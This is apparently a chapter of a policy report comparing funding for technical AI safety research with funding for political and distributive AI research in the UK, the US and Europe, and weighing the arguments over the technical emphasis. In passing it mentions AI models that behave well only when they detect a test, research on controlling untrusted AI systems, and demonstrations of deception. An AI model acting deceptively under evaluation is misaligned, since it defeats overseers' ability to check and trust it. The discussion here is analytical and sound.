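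A multi-year award of $1 million or more is more likely to redirect researchers, chiefly those in neighbouring technical fields. A computer scientist who studies errors in image recognition could use three years of funding to move into AI misalignment, hire several students and build a reputation there, while doing less work on the old topic. Political scientists are less likely to move because their existing work is further from AI safety. The most lasting effect may be on the students, many of whom will finish their training knowing only AI safety well.

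## Funding for political and distributive research

Funding for research on power and distribution appears to have grown since 2023, which is evidence against the claim that the safety programmes displaced it. UK research councils, the European Research Council and American foundations have all funded work on the social and political side of AI in that time. But much of the newest money is for campaigners, community groups and government economists, so academics can compete for far less than the announced totals.

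### The research councils

UKRI announced Responsible AI UK in June 2023, two months after the government set up the taskforce that became AISI. It is a four-year, £31 million programme led from the University of Southampton. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which is part of UKRI, pays for a second programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), which has £15.9 million for 2022 to 2028. The University of Edinburgh runs BRAID with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. The council promised £7.6 million for BRAID's second phase in early 2024, a few months before AISI announced its first grants.

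The two responsible AI programmes are worth £46.9 million together, compared with about £36 million for AISI's three schemes, including what companies and other partners gave to the Alignment Project. Adding ARIA's £59 million puts technical work ahead, but the government did not close its responsible AI programmes to pay for its first safety grants.

Much of this money, however, is not for political research, because "Responsible AI" is a broad label. The three largest Responsible AI UK projects received about £3.5 million each. A team led from Northumbria University studies how the police use probabilistic AI systems, which raises political questions about state power. A Glasgow team is developing ways for people without technical training to audit AI, and one at Queen Mary University of London is examining the limits of language models in medicine and law. The last two projects involve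 the public more than AISI usually asks for, but they are largely evaluation, so interest in testing AI systems extends well beyond the safety funders.

Funding is at greater risk of declining in the next few years, because Responsible AI UK is due to end in about 2027 and BRAID in 2028, and it is unclear what will replace them. If UKRI let both lapse while AISI's budget kept growing, the critics would have a much stronger case. UKRI has contributed to the Alignment Project, and if that money would otherwise have supported social research, some displacement has already happened on a small scale.

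The European Research Council lets applicants choose their own subjects and does not require them to show that their findings will make AI safer. It was funding research on power and technology before 2023, including Lina Dencik's project at Cardiff on data and social justice and Jeremias Adams-Prassl's at Oxford on how employment law applies when software manages workers.

Thomas Dekeyser, a human geographer at the University of Southampton who studies the links between AI and authoritarian politics, recently won funding to examine how AI technologies may change authoritarian rule as well as extend it. He will use qualitative methods to compare these technologies in four countries. His project is one of four at the university that won nearly €7.5 million in total, according to the university's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026). The other three concern political trust,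 the Antarctic ocean and the evolution of marine animals.

An equal split would give Dekeyser almost €1.9 million. However, ERC Starting Grants are normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years, with extra money available for costs such as major equipment, which the oceanographer was more likely to need. Even €1.5 million would provide €300,000 a year, which is more than a systemic grant from AISI, and would last much longer. A project like this needs the time because researchers have to gain access to institutions in several countries.

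The ERC's open competitions also offer scholars of politics an alternative to targeted calls, but a limited one. Starting Grants are for early-career researchers, and studies of AI must compete with excellent proposals on unrelated subjects.

### Cuts in the United States

NSF came closest to directly replacing fairness funding with safety funding. From 2019 it ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, half funded by Amazon. It made the last awards in 2022, and in 2023 it opened its safety programme with Open Philanthropy, also with a planned budget of $20 million. A fairness researcher could reasonably have concluded that safety had replaced fairness.

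But the agreement with Amazon had covered only three years, and the safety programme brought in a different donor. In 2024 NSF also joined several philanthropies, including a Schmidt fund, in a programme of at least $16 million on the responsible design of new technologies. The change seems to reflect which partners were available more than a decision to move money out of fairness research.

NSF did more obvious damage to social research in April 2025, when it began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity because they no longer matched its priorities. Some scholars of AI and politics therefore lost funding while AI safety funding grew. A change of policy under the Trump administration caused the cancellations, and the grants would have been just as vulnerable without any AI safety funding.

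### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations made the largest pledge for political and distributive work in October 2025, when they launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. The founding members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment. Granted AI lists their priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

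The foundations behind the $500 million pledge planned to coordinate their own grants first and pool some money the next year in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Each foundation also continues to make grants by itself. It is hard to tell how much of the pledge is new money, because a foundation could count grants it would have made anyway. By the time of Granted AI's account, MacArthur had given $10 million in "aligned grants", including $2 million each to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

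In May 2026 the pooled fund made its first awards, worth $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and Data & Society, a research institute, received $3 million to lead a project on giving communities a say in how AI is created and used. The project's first phase involves meetings in public libraries. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also includes $10 million for a call that had not yet opened.

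These grants fund work on questions that the safety calls mostly left out. AI Now's grant supports policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and TechEquity's supports work to hold the technology industry responsible for its economic consequences. None of the recipients that Ford named is a university. Several do serious research, and academics may work with them, but the fund itself selects established organisations, so a lecturer in political science cannot apply.

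Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call on 10 September. The call is more accessible than the first round. Projects can last up to three years and receive $75,000 to $1 million, in the same range as many safety grants. The call covers three subjects: education; labour and the economy; and the humanities, arts and culture. The coalition's other two priorities, democracy and security, are not separate subjects, but applicants can propose work on who makes the rules for AI in those three areas.

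Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* excludes most academic research. The funders want the people most affected by AI to set a project's goals and lead the work. They will not support "research-only" projects, meaning those that do not advance community leadership and action. Lead organisations must be American charities, and individuals need such a charity to sponsor them.

A sociologist's study of warehouse surveillance, for example, could qualify if a group of warehouse workers led it and used the results to challenge their employer's software. It would not qualify if the sociologist chose the question and planned only to publish a book. These criteria are a reasonable way to fund social change, but they steer scholars toward activism much as AISI's calls steer them toward practical tools.

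Humanity AI's call also covers evaluation, a subject associated with the safety funders. It will consider "evaluations that center overlooked communities" and ways of auditing whether AI systems work as intended. For example, a computer scientist could use methods familiar to AISI to test whether a school's software misjudges pupils who speak another language at home, but teachers and parents would decide what to measure.

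### The concentration of power

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit known mainly for its work on catastrophic risk, offered up to $4 million in total for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power. This was small compared with the safety programmes, but the institute had supported AI safety for years. Donors interested in safety and donors interested in power are therefore less sharply divided than they appear from the government calls.

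By asking for ways to counter concentrated power, the institute also assumed an answer to one political question. A scholar who thought that strict licensing of a few AI companies would be safer than wide access might have felt awkward applying. An open research council could fund research on both sides of that dispute.

Another funder had already offered money for the subject when Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and their partners left it out of their multi-agent call in 2026. But a single $4 million call is not a stable source of funding, particularly for technical work on giving small organisations access to capable AI.

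### Who pays for research on AI and work

AI companies and donors who made their money in technology pay for a noticeable share of the new research on jobs. Microsoft offers $75,000 for researchers who join the fourth group of fellows at its AI Economy Institute (Saeed, 2026, *AI Economy Institute Senior Fellows Fellowship Cohort 4 Open*). Anthropic began offering grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for studies of AI's economic effects in 2025. These sums could pay for a survey or some months of a research assistant's time, but not for a team that follows workers for several years.

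The companies have an interest in the results. A finding that AI raises productivity helps them sell it, while a finding that its profits go to a few firms could lead to higher taxes or stricter competition rules. This interest does not make the research unreliable, and the companies hold usage data that economists badly need. But a scholar whose next project depends on that data may be reluctant to offend the company that supplies it.

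The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised much more. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it committed at least $1 billion over the following year to several causes, including "jobs and economic impact". It did not divide the sum among them, so this cannot yet be counted as a large budget for labour research.

The foundation's completed grants show that such totals can easily mislead. It gave $50 million to community organisations in its first People-First AI Fund and another $50 million to 163 non-profits in October 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the second group provides local services, arts and journalism. Recipients can use the money as they wish and need not adopt any particular AI product. The grants may spread the benefits of AI, but they do not fund academic research on who receives those benefits.

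The same caution applies to the $1 billion that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised in July 2025 to spend over 15 years. The aim is distributive, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the money would help create AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers.

Besides its AI at Work grants, Schmidt Sciences gave about $11 million to 23 teams in late 2025 for AI in the humanities. Most of that money supports using AI to study subjects such as history and archaeology, not research on the politics of AI.

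Another Schmidt organisation, Schmidt Philanthropies, is working with the Rockefeller Foundation and a government partner to back the Institute for Human Flourishing, a new research and policy lab in the Global South. The institute's subject is distributive, but the Rockefeller Foundation's *As World Leaders Gather at the UN* introduces it as a lab that "Sets Out To Prove AI Can Create Opportunity", a claim that a research council would normally want an applicant to test.

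### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced funding for both kinds of research. It promised AISI an additional £120 million, and £10 million a year to lead the UK's work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The two figures do not measure the same thing, so they cannot be compared directly.

The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million. Over three years it would be £40 million a year, four times the £10 million a year for economics, but over ten it would be £12 million a year, only slightly more. The £120 million is also in addition to AISI's existing budget of £66 million a year, while the Treasury did not specify how much of the £10 million is new. AISI's work also costs more, because it needs computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, whereas an economist with access to tax records can produce an important study fairly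 cheaply.

The wider package still shows the government's priorities. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up £621 million of itemised spending, two-thirds of it for security. The security spending included AISI's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for finding weaknesses in software. After the Budget four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total for AI at more than £700 million. Most of this money is for laboratories, companies and public services, so the whole package should not be counted as research funding that social scientists failed to win.

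The £10 million a year is probably for the AI Economics Institute, whose remit closely matches the Treasury's description. The government set it up in June 2026 under the Treasury and DSIT and modelled it on AISI. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who co-directs an MIT centre on inequality and work.

In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute asks distributive questions more directly than any safety funder has. It asks how AI changes the division of income between capital and labour, and how this affects richer and poorer households. It also asks how profits are spread across companies, whether markets become more concentrated, and under what conditions AI helps workers. AISI's systemic call had treated market structure mainly as a possible source of risk, whereas the institute proposes to study the distribution of gains as a subject in its own right.

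The institute is less suited to political questions. It does not set policy, and the government's current policy questions will shape its research. An economist could help it estimate how a tax on AI profits would affect households, but the agenda leaves little room for a political theorist who doubts that the Treasury should decide how to share those profits.

In a joint statement published by the AI Economics Institute (2026), the government and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to form a working group to speed up the research. The statement mentions labour markets, productivity and growth, but not market concentration, the subject on which the four companies have the most at stake. The statement is short and does not rule out work on concentration, but the institute's independence will be easier to judge once it publishes on that subject.

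It is uncertain how much of the October money will reach academics. AISI has awarded a little over £15 million of its own money in grants. If that came from two annual budgets of £66 million each, the share was about 11%. The same share would be nearly £14 million of the new £120 million, and £1.1 million a year of the economics money, enough for five projects of £200,000 each.

The real share could be higher, because the AI Economics Institute has promised to commission outside research and to avoid duplicating work that universities do as well or better. Access to data may matter more to academics than the money. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share information about their use of AI, and the institute is taking over an existing data partnership with LinkedIn. It will also explore whether the government can open more of its data to researchers.

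This funding would steer research in its own way. The institute hopes to help "orient the research community" toward the most pressing policy questions. That would probably lead more economists to study AI and work, but could also draw them toward questions that ministers already find useful.

### How the two pools compare

The table separates funders' pledges from their known awards. Awards are closer to actual spending, though many recipients receive their money over several years.

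| Programme | Promised or budgeted | Known awards | Length of grants | Open to academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m | Up to £4m | About a year | Yes, in the UK |
| Alignment Project | £27m | £27m | Up to two years | Yes, worldwide |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | No overall figure | Varies by call | Some calls |
| Schmidt Sciences, first safety round | $10m | $10m | Not given | Yes |
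| **Responsible AI** | | | | |
| Responsible AI UK | £31m | About £10m to the three largest projects | Up to four years | Yes |
| BRAID | £15.9m | No overall figure | Varies, within a programme ending in 2028 | Yes, mainly arts and humanities |
| **Political and distributive** | | | | |
| ERC, Dekeyser's project | No fixed sum for the subject | Probably about €1.5m | Normally five years | Yes, by open competition |
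| Humanity AI | $500m | $8m from the pooled fund | Up to three years in the open call | Rarely as leaders, and only in the US |
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Up to $4m | No overall figure | Not given | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, sharing AI's benefits | $10m to $30m | No overall figure | Not given | Yes |
| UK research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | None announced | Not given | Probably through commissions |

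Funders have pledged more for political and distributive work than for safety, but known awards for safety are larger. The four safety programmes are worth about $137 million at the exchange rate in the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the Humanity AI pledge is more than three times that. The safety programmes have awarded about $52 million, not counting ARIA, while Humanity AI's pooled fund has awarded $8 million. Including its members' separate grants would narrow the gap, but those grants go mostly to organisations outside universities.

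Parallel growth best describes these figures. Public concern about AI gave both safety donors and social justice foundations reasons to spend more, and there is no clear case of a funder closing a political programme to pay for a safety one. However, the totals do not rule out displacement inside universities, because a department could hire an AI safety researcher instead of a scholar of inequality without any grant for inequality research disappearing.

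Safety funders mainly pay academics for technical work, and Humanity AI mainly pays non-profits and communities to change how people use and govern AI. Government economists are beginning to study the distribution of income. This leaves a gap in academic research on who should control AI, which still depends largely on general research councils when it is neither technical nor tied to a campaign.

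Some governance scholars can draw on more than one pool of funding. Gina Neff, who won a systemic grant to study how workers respond to AI risks, is also deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK. The law and democracy specialists ARIA funded could plausibly approach Humanity AI if they worked with American communities. These scholars study practical institutions, so they can present their work as being about safety to one funder and about public control to another.

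The move is harder for scholars whose work has no immediate use. If a political theorist in Britain wanted to examine whether private companies have the right to build very powerful AI, the project would be too far from technical safety for AISI, in the wrong country for Humanity AI, and about the wrong kind of question for the AI Economics Institute. The ERC or a UK research council could still fund it, but it would have to compete with other work in political theory.

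## Arguments over the technical emphasis

Critics of the AI safety calls say that social and political questions belong to the field the funders claim to support, and that other funders do not cover them. Either point, if true, would be a reason to object to a funder's narrow focus. Otherwise, people generally accept that funders specialise, as when a cancer charity declines to pay for heart research.

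### What counts as AI safety

The broadest definition of the field comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?* They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many safety researchers already say that their field is about preventing harm. In practice, they often limit it to catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering.
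2. Neither limit fits the work that everyone counts as safety research. Most experiments use today's models, and a language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces bomb-making instructions: both reflect the text it learned from. An engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power, and proposals to license powerful models.
3. Both limits make the field worse at preventing harm, because they rule out some projects and experts before anyone has compared their merits.
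4. The field should therefore include work on bias, privacy and economic harm, and funders should consider projects that make no mention of catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that research on catastrophes would lose out, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect that it is not.

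Their reply depends on funders being able to compare very different projects. Reviewers would have to weigh a small reduction in the chance of an unprecedented disaster against a measurable fall in unfair loan decisions, and few panels could judge both. A funder can avoid that comparison by issuing a narrow call, which is a reasonable way to run one grant programme but would be a poor way to define a field.

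A funder can also widen its topics and still take an engineering approach to them. AISI's sources for the systemic grants include Dobbe and Weidinger et al., and Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite both among those who link AI safety to safety engineering.

Even the broad definition may leave out some of the research that critics want funded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power as a safety topic, but they concede that questions about power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". A study of how an AI monopoly weakens elections would count as safety research, but a study of whether any company has the right to make decisions for millions of people might not, because the answer could be no even if the decisions harmed nobody. Critics who want the second study funded have to argue that it matters in its own right.

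Some critics therefore reject the label "AI safety" altogether. In November 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". Chen is policy director at Data & Society, which later won a Humanity AI grant.

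Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, are more concerned with what would work. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. In July 2023, just after the UK had put £100 million into its AI taskforce, they wrote that the prevailing technical agenda was already "inadequate to address critical questions". They favoured a sociotechnical approach, which Lazar described in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing an AI system's risks within the wider social systems it belongs to.

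Lazar and Nelson claimed that only this approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. That is a good reason to add social research, but not to cut technical research. For example, if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, catching it requires a technical method. Lazar also tried to bring the two sides together. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), he helped organise a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. In October 2024 AISI opened the systemic grants, through which it sought much of the research Lazar and Nelson wanted, but it returned to mainly technical subjects in 2025.

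Funders can reply that each of them may specialise as long as others cover the rest. That argument is fairly strong for bias and the economics of AI, which the UK government supports through other bodies and schemes, but weaker for the concentration of power. The multi-agent call excluded that topic, and the Future of Life Institute's call on it was small.

Funding from other sources might not be enough. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect whom governments treat as experts. If ministers ask for advice on "AI safety" and hear only from people who work on models, a well-funded sociologist of AI may still have little influence on what they decide.

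### Independence from governments and companies

A government that uses AI, promotes it and wants AI companies to invest has reasons not to pay for research that might embarrass it. Officials can avoid embarrassment without suppressing findings, either by leaving a subject out of the call for proposals or by writing a contract that makes researchers careful about what they say.

Governments have changed the subjects that their safety bodies work on. Fortune (2025) reported that when AISI changed its name, it said it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. This came days after the US and the UK declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris. Some existing work continued, and the Alan Turing Institute's team, funded by a systemic grant, still published its findings on disinformation in 2026.

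In 2023 the Biden administration told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create a consortium on AI safety. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and refocused it on AI innovation and adoption, partly to carry out President Trump's AI action plan, according to The National (2026). The new task groups still cover bias, according to the American standards body ANSI (2026). The consortium works through research agreements with its members rather than calls for proposals, so its history shows how a government's priorities can change but not whether officials put pressure on academics.

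The contract for the Alignment Project is more direct evidence about academics. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for projects that the department itself funds, gives researchers ownership of the intellectual property they create. They can spend a research grant on publishing their results, giving evidence to parliamentary committees and offering independent advice to government, but not on lobbying or political activities. A researcher who found that ministers had underestimated a danger could use the grant to publish the finding and explain it to MPs, but not to campaign for a new law.

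Similar rules apply to grants outside AI. In January 2016 the British government's Cabinet Office announced a clause to stop charities and others from using public money to campaign against government policy. The University of Southampton's *Anti Lobbying Clause* recounts that the government paused the plan that April, after critics warned that it could prevent academics from using their research to inform policy. In December it issued new standards instead. The Cabinet Office's *New standards in government grants* describes academic autonomy as "critical to the strength of science and research" and approves publishing and policy advice for all government research grants. DSIT's contract repeats the list of approved activities almost word for word. Historic England's *Ineligible Expenditure* similarly bans lobbying and political activity for heritage grants.

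Other clauses give DSIT considerable power over a project:

- The department can change a project's scope or the size of its grant by giving reasonable written notice. Researchers cannot change the project themselves.
- It can suspend, reduce or reclaim the grant if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute".
- Either side can end the agreement without a reason, on 30 working days' notice.

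A university lawyer could not promise a researcher that harsh, well-publicised criticism of DSIT would never count as bringing the department into disrepute, though DSIT may intend these powers for fraud and failing projects. The contract lets researchers spend the grant on publishing but does not guarantee them a right to publish. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project.

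The contract shows what officials could do, but not whether they have done it. DSIT, unlike ARIA, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could request every notice that changed a project's scope. If several of those notices followed critical findings, they would be much better evidence of interference than the wording of the contract.

NSF cancelled misinformation grants in 2025, which shows that a state funder can withdraw money for political reasons. Outside review, like that for AISI's systemic grants, makes it harder for officials to favour particular applicants, but it cannot protect a funded project from a later change of policy.

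Several AI companies help to pay for the Alignment Project. Research that makes models follow instructions can also make those models easier to sell, while research on whether the companies should have so much power offers them no such benefit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, a developer can engage in "safety-washing" by advertising its commitment to safety while opposing rules on the harm its products do now.

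The technical emphasis can be explained without AI company funding. ARIA designed Safeguarded AI with public money, and Schmidt Sciences excluded governance research from its first call, which had no company co-funder. Both would probably have made the same choices if AI companies had never funded any grants.

### The funders' case

Funders can defend calls for technical proposals by arguing that public and charitable money should pay for research that companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for such gaps. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by research approach, and considers whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

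The table sets some of their results beside calls that cover similar ground.

| Approach | Company papers | Similar call |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
| Interpretability | 19 | Schmidt Sciences pilot, 2026 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Schmidt Sciences, 2024 |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 | ARIA, Safeguarded AI |
| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | Multi-agent call, 2026 |
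| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | Alignment Project |

Training models on human feedback began as a safety method, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, which gives companies a commercial reason to study it. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in multi-agent safety, safety by design or "model organisms" (simple demonstrations of faults such as deception, built to test remedies). On this evidence, ARIA's programme and the multi-agent call addressed gaps in company research.

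The argument is weaker for evaluation, the subject that critics complain about most. Companies published more papers on it than on seven of the ten other approaches. There is still good reason to pay outsiders to do it, because companies want their own products to pass. The count leaves out unpublished research and ends in mid-2024, so companies may have filled some of the gaps since.

The same argument supports political research at least as well. An AI company has even less reason to pay for a study of whether it is too powerful than for a study of how AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues compared technical approaches only with one another, so their results cannot justify preferring technical research to political research.

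Funders can also argue that technical results are easier to check. Another team can rerun a test or verify a proof, while scholars may argue for decades about whether an institution has legitimate authority. This matters to a government body that has to account for its spending.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that technical work on existing systems is easier to assess, but add that work aimed at future systems also assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to more capable and perhaps very different ones. Anyone who favours technical work because it is easier to check therefore has reason to prefer tests of existing systems, which companies already carry out, to much of the longer-term alignment research that AISI now supports. They also have reason to favour some distributive research, because an economist can measure whether pay fell at firms that adopted AI, and others can repeat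 the analysis with the same payroll records.

A related defence is that governments need reliable tests before they can enforce limits on AI. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety work usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has occurred. Most people would accept both assumptions about a large power cut. They disagree much more about what makes a hiring decision unfair, and a regulator cannot use a better test to decide which definition of fairness to adopt. Regulators would need research on both the test and the definition at about the same time.

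AISI can also point to its limited mandate. On the government's grants site, AISI describes the Alignment Project's questions in terms of risks to "our collective security". On the project's own site, it argues that the benefits of advanced AI, such as medical breakthroughs, depend on powerful systems reliably acting as people intend. A security institute that funded research on who should own AI companies would be working outside its expertise and might look partisan.

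Critics who worry about state influence should have some sympathy with this defence. If officials are tempted to avoid awkward findings, a government department is a bad funder for research on the government's own power, and a research council that lets academics judge the proposals would be better.

The defence is limited because ministers decide AISI's mandate and could widen it, and AISI itself asked about jobs and market structure in 2024. Schmidt Sciences cannot use the defence at all, because no minister restricts what it funds.

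### Research or advocacy

Some people who want stricter AI rules make almost the opposite complaint, that donors fund too much governance research and too little political campaigning. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued this in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*.

Green-Lowe argues that AI companies have strong incentives to release dangerous systems, and that laws might change those incentives but new knowledge will not. On this view, politicians pass such laws only if someone persuades them to. Green-Lowe estimates that about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates work on AI governance in the United States, and considers most of the research too abstract to help because it rarely deals with a particular law.

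The central claim is about staffing. Researchers mainly make advocates more effective, so each researcher is worth less when there are few advocates to help. Suppose that every researcher makes each advocate 1% more effective, and that research has no other use. The total effect is then:

advocates × (1 + 0.01 × researchers)

With 56 advocates and 200 researchers, the model gives 56 × 3 = 168. If one researcher becomes an advocate, the result rises to 57 × 2.99, or about 170. The best division of the 256 people is 178 advocates and 78 researchers, which gives about 317. In this model, advocates should outnumber researchers however useful each researcher is.

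That result depends on the assumption that research works only through advocates. A valid safety test can protect people as soon as a company uses it, and a regulator may read a legal study that no campaigner has promoted. In the model, everyone is also equally good at both jobs, although many researchers would make poor lobbyists.

The estimate of 200 researchers is also a poor guide to universities, because it leaves out technical alignment researchers and professors with no link to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group, and so mostly reflects the staffing of specialist organisations. Green-Lowe also had a personal stake in the argument, because several major donors had refused to fund the Center for AI Policy. Open Philanthropy said in its rejection that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce, partly because such groups receive less favourable tax treatment.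 In Britain, DSIT's contract would bar grant holders from spending their grants on lobbying.

Green-Lowe partly blames the donors' staff, most of whom have research backgrounds and may feel more comfortable with research proposals. The series recommends written scoring criteria as a remedy. AISI's published criteria for the Alignment Project still favoured some kinds of work over others. Written criteria make a funder's preferences easier to see and challenge but do not remove them.

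The case for advocacy is strongest when experts already agree on a policy. If most of them want companies to report serious AI accidents, a campaigner who can win votes for the idea may add much more than another paper supporting it. The case is much weaker for the questions that critics of the safety programmes want academics to study. People disagree about who should control AI, and nobody yet knows how its gains will be divided. A donor who moved money from research to campaigning on those questions would be promoting one answer before anyone had properly compared it with the others.
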